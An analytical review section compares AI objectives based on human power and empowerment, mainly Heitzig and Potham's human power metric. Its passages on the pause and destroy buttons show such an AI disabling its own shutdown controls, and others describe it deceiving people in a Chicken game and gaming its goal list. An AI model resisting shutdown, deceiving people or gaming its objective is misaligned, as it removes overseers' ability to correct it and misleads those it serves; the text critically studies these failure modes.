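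Even the original form of empowerment leaves out some choices that POWER includes. Turner and colleagues point out that it depends on an arbitrary number of steps and measures only where the agent can end up. Suppose a traveller chooses one of two restaurants, then stays at one of two hotels. On one route, each restaurant leads to a different hotel. On another, the traveller can reach either hotel from either restaurant. Empowerment is 1 bit on both routes, whether measured after one step or two. If the reward at each place is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and both stops count equally, the traveller can average 0.62 per stop on the first route and 0.67 on the second, because the second allows a separate choice at each stop. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a version of empowerment based on whole paths might fix this.

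POWER has the opposite weakness, because it counts options that a person will never use or may not know about. Yang and colleagues have good reason to care about the difference. If an assistant carried a bystander wherever they might want to go, a measure of which places people can reach would show no loss, even though the bystander's own actions would no longer decide where they went.

The experiments, though, measure something closer to available options. The estimation procedure in the revised paper tries each of a person's possible first actions equally often, then has everyone move at random for the remaining steps and records where the person ends up. This avoids the problem with predictable people. In the revised experiments, the user and the bystander follow planned routes to their goals. If those routes are fixed and the horizon is one step, the formal definition gives the bystander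 zero empowerment with any assistant, so no assistant could count as disempowering them. The theorem and the experiments therefore use different measures. Because the procedure also has the assistant move at random for the remaining steps, an assistant that is about to block a door is given no more weight than one that happens to be standing there.

None of these people adapt to the assistant. In the first version of the paper, the user and the bystander learned alongside an assistant that moved at random, and their policies then stayed fixed, like the human's in the experiments by Harris and simonsdsuo. Adapting would probably help less here than in those experiments. A bystander who can't move boxes can't learn a way past one that blocks the only exit, though they might learn to leave the hallway before the assistant arrives. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024)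 includes experiments in which a person's policy changes alongside the assistant's, but that assistant serves a single user and there is no bystander.

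## What would an AI do if its objective were human power?

Yang and colleagues found that an assistant that raises one person's influence can lower a bystander's. Heitzig and Potham propose an AI whose only objective is the power of everyone it affects, with the most weight on those who have the least. The AI uses a model of the world, a list of goals that each person might have, and a prediction of how each person would act with each goal. It doesn't know which goals people actually have and doesn't try to find out. They designed the objective and tested it on a small grid in 2025, then derived most of the formulas from axioms in 2026. The result is the most developed definition of people's power in a stochastic game with an AI and many people.

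### From one goal to everyone's future

A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which a person is at home. The human power metric starts from single goals and builds up:

- A person's capability C for a goal is the discounted chance of attaining it. C is 1 if the present state satisfies the goal. Otherwise it is γ_h times the average C of the next state, or 0 if the game has ended. At γ_h = 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in three steps has C = 0.97.
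- One person's power is I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, where the sum runs over the person's possible goals.
- All people's power at one moment is P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum runs over people.
- Long-term power is L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^u · 2^(−ηP_u))^ρ]. Here P_u is the value of P after u steps, and E averages over possible futures.

The AI picks its actions at random but favours those that lead to a high L. An action that leads to one more bit of L is 2^β_r times as likely, or 32 times at β_r = 5. Heitzig and Potham don't want the AI always to take the highest-scoring action, because the metric probably misses some aspects of power, and fully maximising the metric could badly damage them.

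In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham prove how much of this follows from their axioms:

| Step | What the axioms require | What Heitzig and Potham choose |
|---|---|---|
| Capability for one goal | an average of some increasing function of the next state's capability | the plain average, times γ_h |
| One person's power | log₂ Σ C^ζ, with ζ above 1 | ζ = 2 |
| All people's power | −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), with ξ above 0 | the size of ξ |
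| Power over time | discounting, with a preference for even power, for uneven power or for neither | a preference for even power (η above 0) |
| Power under uncertainty | a dislike of uncertainty, a liking for it or neither | a dislike of uncertainty (ρ above 0) |

They call the choice in the first row pragmatic because it is the easiest form that works. The formula for one person's power is better justified. The exponent ζ comes from requiring that an equal delay to every goal never changes which of two situations gives more power. The logarithm comes from requiring that power adds up across unrelated games. For example, someone who can attain either of two goals in one game (1 bit) and any of four in another (2 bits) can attain any of eight combinations (3 bits).

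In general, a person who can surely attain any one of k goals has log₂ k bits. Uncertainty lowers this. If each of two goals succeeds with probability p when the person tries for it, then at ζ = 2 the person has log₂(2p²) bits, which is 0.70 at p = 0.9. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. Full control over k outcomes gives log₂ k bits, a single fixed outcome gives 0, and a lottery over k outcomes that the person can't influence gives −log₂ k. (These one-step examples leave out goals that the present state already satisfies. The 2026 paper counts them, which keeps each person's power from going below zero.)

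Requiring ζ to exceed 1 can make an unreliable choice count as less power than no choice. At p = 0.7, the person with two goals has −0.03 bits, slightly less than somebody with one certain outcome and no choice. The AI would therefore rather settle the matter itself than offer a choice that works seven times in ten. This follows from an axiom that Heitzig and Potham call reliability preference, under which shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. Anyone who thinks an unreliable choice is still better than none should reject this axiom.

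### Whose power counts for most

The formula for P gives little weight to people who already have a lot of power. Suppose one person and k others each have 1 bit of power, which means each can choose between two goals. Heitzig and Potham prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to the others can make up for taking away the first person's last bit. This protects the person from losing that bit for the benefit of one other person when ξ = 1, and of up to three others when ξ = 2.

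The protection fails when enough other people stand to gain. At ξ = 1 with two others, the AI would take the person's last choice if this let each of the others attain more than four goals instead of two. If a million others could each attain 1,024 goals, giving about 525,000 of them one extra goal each would be enough to outweigh the person's loss. To protect one person's last choice against a million people who can each attain two goals, ξ would have to be about 20. Heitzig and Potham concede that their inequality aversion may already look extreme and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights, but ξ = 1 provides no such right in a large population.

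Inequality aversion applies to bits, so it doesn't always lead to equal shares of resources. If each unit of money buys the same number of bits, the AI splits the money evenly between two people. But if a person's bits equal the square of their share, splitting one unit evenly gives each person a quarter of a bit, while giving it all to one person gives that person a full bit. In that case, at ξ = 1, the AI gives all the money to one person.

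The sums over people and over time have another consequence, which Heitzig and Potham don't discuss. Every term is positive, so each additional person lowers P, and each additional moment lowers L, however powerful people are. Take one person, with ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1 and γ_r = 0.99:

| What happens | Sum over time | L |
|---|---|---|
| the person keeps 2 bits for ever | 25 | −4.6 |
| the game ends now with the person at 0 bits | 1 | 0 |
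| the person stays at 0 bits for ever | 100 | −6.6 |

If the modeller treats the end of the world as the end of the game, the AI prefers it to a future in which the person keeps 2 bits. To avoid this, the modeller has to represent a ruined world as a state that continues. Heitzig and Potham do this in their example with a destroy button, but their general definition allows a game to stop. Both papers fix the set of people, so the AI can't raise its score by reducing their number. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics in larger settings, and an AI that could influence birth rates would face one immediately.

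### Menus, confirmations and promises

A person who can make mistakes doesn't benefit from endless options. Suppose the AI can offer a menu of any length, and each item fulfils a different goal. The person picks the right item with probability e^β_h/(e^β_h + k − 1), where k is the number of items and β_h measures how reliably the person chooses. At β_h = 3 and ζ = 2:

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Power in bits |
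|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 |

The best menu length is (e^β_h − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about 19 items here. Empowerment originally meant the most information that a person's actions could carry about what follows, and an AI that maximised it would offer as many items as possible. At ζ = 2, a person choosing from the best menu picks wrongly almost half the time, unless β_h is very small. Most people would probably want a shorter menu, although Heitzig and Potham describe their AI's menu as one that doesn't overwhelm people.

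Mistakes also give the AI a reason to ask for confirmation. In another example, a person wants the AI to do either A or B, and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The AI acts only after a set number of matching answers in a row, and starts again if one doesn't match. With γ_h = 0.99, the person's capability for either goal is:

| Answers needed | Chance of the wrong task | Capability in the 2025 paper | Capability in the 2026 paper |
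|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.984 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.988 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.980 | 0.941 |

The AI asks back twice in the 2025 version, which leaves out the time that the first round of answers takes, and once in the 2026 version, which includes it. Either way, most of the benefit comes from asking once. A more patient person would have to answer more often, about four times at γ_h = 0.9999. These figures assume that the AI's objective counts only the person's power at the moment of asking.

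The AI also has a reason to make promises. For example, it might be able to do A, do B, or label two buttons and commit to doing what the labels say. In the 2025 model, a person facing unlabelled buttons expects the worst from both and presses one at random, so they have −1 bit of power at ζ = 2. If the AI simply does A, they have 0 bits. Labelled buttons give them up to 1 bit, but are better than simply doing A only if the person presses the right one more than 71% of the time. The 2026 paper proves a general version for one perfectly rational person, in which the AI does best to commit to the policy it would have followed anyway. The commitment helps the person by letting them know what the AI will do, and doesn't give the AI an advantage over them, as tearing off the steering wheel does for a driver in a game of chicken.

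### The pause button and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham's most important test is whether the AI lets people stop it. Suppose a person can attain 100 goals with the AI's help and 90 without it. A working pause button adds one goal, because the person can choose whether the AI runs, and a working destroy button adds another. The AI can disable either button. It expects the person to keep it paused for a fraction p of the time and to press the destroy button with probability q at each step.

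The person loses ten goals while the AI is paused. With γ_r = 0.99 and ξη = 1, the AI leaves the pause button working if p is below about 1/11. If the AI is destroyed, the person loses the same ten goals permanently. When p is 1%, the AI leaves the destroy button working only if q is below about 0.08%. Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most combinations of numbers, the AI will disable the destroy button and allow pausing, unless the person is too likely to use either button or depends too much on the AI's help.

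That last condition matters a great deal. In the example, the AI increases the person's attainable goals by only about a tenth. If its help matters more, it tolerates less pausing:

| Goals without the AI | Goals with the AI | Largest p at which the pause button stays on |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 9% |
| 50 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1% |

In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham calculated that with p and q both at 1%, the AI would disable both buttons only if the person could attain about one goal without it. Under the formulas in the 2026 paper, the threshold is about 49 goals. An AI that doubles what a person can do is therefore close to disabling the buttons rather than being paused 1% of the time.

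*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the philosopher Elliott Thornley's standard for an AI that people can safely stop. The AI should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should not try to prevent or cause the button press. An AI that disables its destroy button fails this standard. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI would sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused, but argue that this isn't clearly undesirable, because the AI refuses only when doing so increases people's power by the metric. This defence works only if the AI's model is right. People need a stop button most when the model is wrong, and an AI that overestimates how much it helps will disable the button more readily.

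### When more power isn't what people want

The AI also protects people's power against their own wishes. Suppose someone can attain 100 goals and might take a pill that causes a permanent coma. With γ_r = 0.99, the AI provides the pill only if it estimates that the chance of their taking it at any given step is below about one in a million. The AI counts the option to take the pill as a small gain in power and taking it as a huge loss, and it gives no weight to the person's reasons for wanting it. Jacob Cannell's forum essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that much of what people value can be explained as a means to empowerment. But he makes exceptions, such as sexual attraction and love, which a metric that counts only attainable goals leaves out.

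The AI may also lie. In one of the 2025 examples, two people with a single goal each play a version of Chicken. If both back down, each achieves their goal with probability 3/4. If only one insists, that person is certain to succeed and the other has a 1/3 chance. If both insist, each has a 1/6 chance. The AI does best by making each person believe the other will insist, so that both back down. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, P is then −1.8, compared with −3.3 in either pure-strategy equilibrium. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for the gap between what people believe about one another and what the AI predicts.

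### How the AI gets ahead of the people it serves

The AI's own power appears nowhere in these formulas, so they place no limit on its growth. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI that opens boxes of switches that each control some aspect of the world. The person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches, and only the AI can read the rest. If each box holds three switches for the person and seven for the AI, then after five boxes the person controls 15 switches and the AI controls 35.

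The AI hands over the readable switches at once because they increase the person's power. It keeps the others because they are useless to the person, and handing them over would delay the next box. It doesn't use them, since it doesn't know how the person would want them set. But if the next box opens only after somebody has flipped these switches, the AI flips them. The person keeps gaining power but falls further behind the AI. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem, as long as people's power keeps rising.

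An AI that controlled most of the switches would be dangerous if it broke down or turned against people. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that at every step it might stop working, or even start minimising people's power. That should give it a reason to keep people from depending on it, and to leave dangerous switches alone. They haven't analysed how well this would work. Another risk is that the AI chooses partly at random. It only tends towards good actions, so if one of the switches destroys the world, the AI will press it with some small probability.

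### The experiment

The 2025 paper includes the programme's only experiment with an AI that learned to pursue this objective. A simulated person on a small grid is trying to reach a certain square, but the way is blocked by a locked door that the person can't open. The AI isn't given the person's goal and treats every open square as a possible one. It can fetch a key and unlock the door.

Training had two phases. The program first learned how a person with each possible goal would move, assuming the worst from the AI. It then kept this model of the person fixed while the AI learned to increase the person's power, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and both discount factors at 0.99. Heitzig and Potham ran the training five times from different random starting points. In all five runs, the AI fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way so that the person could pass.

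The AI learned this sequence without any reward for keys or doors, so the objective can produce useful help when the right action is clear. But unlocking the door makes more squares reachable, which would increase almost any measure of a person's options, and Heitzig and Potham report no comparison with another objective. The experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test how the AI divides power among people, and it had no buttons that would stop the AI. Heitzig and Potham are also unsure whether the second phase of learning would converge in larger environments. The 2026 paper leaves further tests to a companion paper.

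### How the metric differs from POWER and empowerment

If ζ = 1 and a person never makes mistakes, their average chance of attaining a goal is 2^I divided by the number of goals. This average is close to POWER, with goals in place of reward functions. Unlike POWER, the full metric excludes luck. An agent with only one possible end state has a POWER of 1/2 when rewards are uniformly distributed, but 0 bits on the full metric if each end state is a goal. Going from two end states to four raises POWER from 0.67 to 0.80 and the full metric from 1 bit to 2.

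POWER also assumes best possible play, while the human power metric uses a model of what a fallible person would do. The people in that model don't respond to the AI's policy, but they can respond to what it has already done, which makes them more adaptable than the frozen human in the experiments by Harris and simonsdsuo.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares the human power metric with the original form of empowerment. In its example, a person with four possible goals has three steps to act. One AI policy gives the person seven switches unrelated to any goal and blocks every goal. A second policy freezes the switches and lets the person attain whichever goal they choose. The first policy gives the person 9 bits of empowerment and the second only 3.7, so an AI that maximised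 empowerment would choose the first. The second policy scores higher on the human power metric, giving the person 2 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed this case to make empowerment fail. They also drew 1,000 sets of 50 random situations and made every outcome a possible goal, so that all influence was useful. Rankings by empowerment and by individual power still agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. The two measures are not interchangeable even in these situations, which favour agreement.

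### What the AI counts as a goal, and whom it overlooks

The metric's list of goals gives it an advantage over empowerment, but it is also a weakness because the score depends on how the list is written. Suppose a person can go to the library or the park. If these are the only goals, the person scores 1 bit and loses all of it when the AI closes the park. If the list treats each of ten chairs in the library as a separate goal, the person scores 3.5 bits and loses only 0.14. An AI that can influence the list can therefore raise its score without helping anyone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could game the choice of goals in this way, and don't claim that the metric is a safe objective on its own. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest making every state of the model a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list, but the score then depends on how finely the model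 divides the world into states.

The model of human behaviour creates a similar risk. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce a convenient but inaccurate model, leading the AI to overestimate how much it helps. They call for independent attempts to break the whole approach, but nobody other than them and their collaborators appears to have published one.

*Agentic AI* (2026), a work on AI assistants, points out that empowering users can be dangerous in itself, such as when somebody is planning an attack, and can set users against one another. For example, a right to have information about oneself erased empowers the person who uses it but limits those who want to publish or search for it. The same objections apply to an AI whose objective is human power.

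Heitzig and Potham partly address conflicts over power, because their AI weighs one person's gain against another's loss and favours the weaker party. But they say they have not studied people's ability to influence one another's power, which is the most serious gap in a theory meant for many people. When the AI works out what one person can attain, it averages over everything the others might want. Suppose a woman can surely attain either of two goals unless her neighbour locks her in, and locking her in is one of the neighbour's hundred possible goals. The AI puts the danger at 1% and scores her power at 0.97 bits instead of 1. If the neighbour is determined to lock her in, she can attain neither goal, but her score stays the same because the AI forms no beliefs about what the neighbour actually wants.

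Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the AI gradually learns which goals people have and gives those goals more weight. This could let the AI recognise a hostile neighbour, but the compromise would give up the idea that an AI can be safe and useful without knowing what anyone wants. They also suggest measuring the power of groups by the goals their members could attain together. This measure would include what France, Germany and Italy could do jointly in the Council, which a sum over individuals leaves out.
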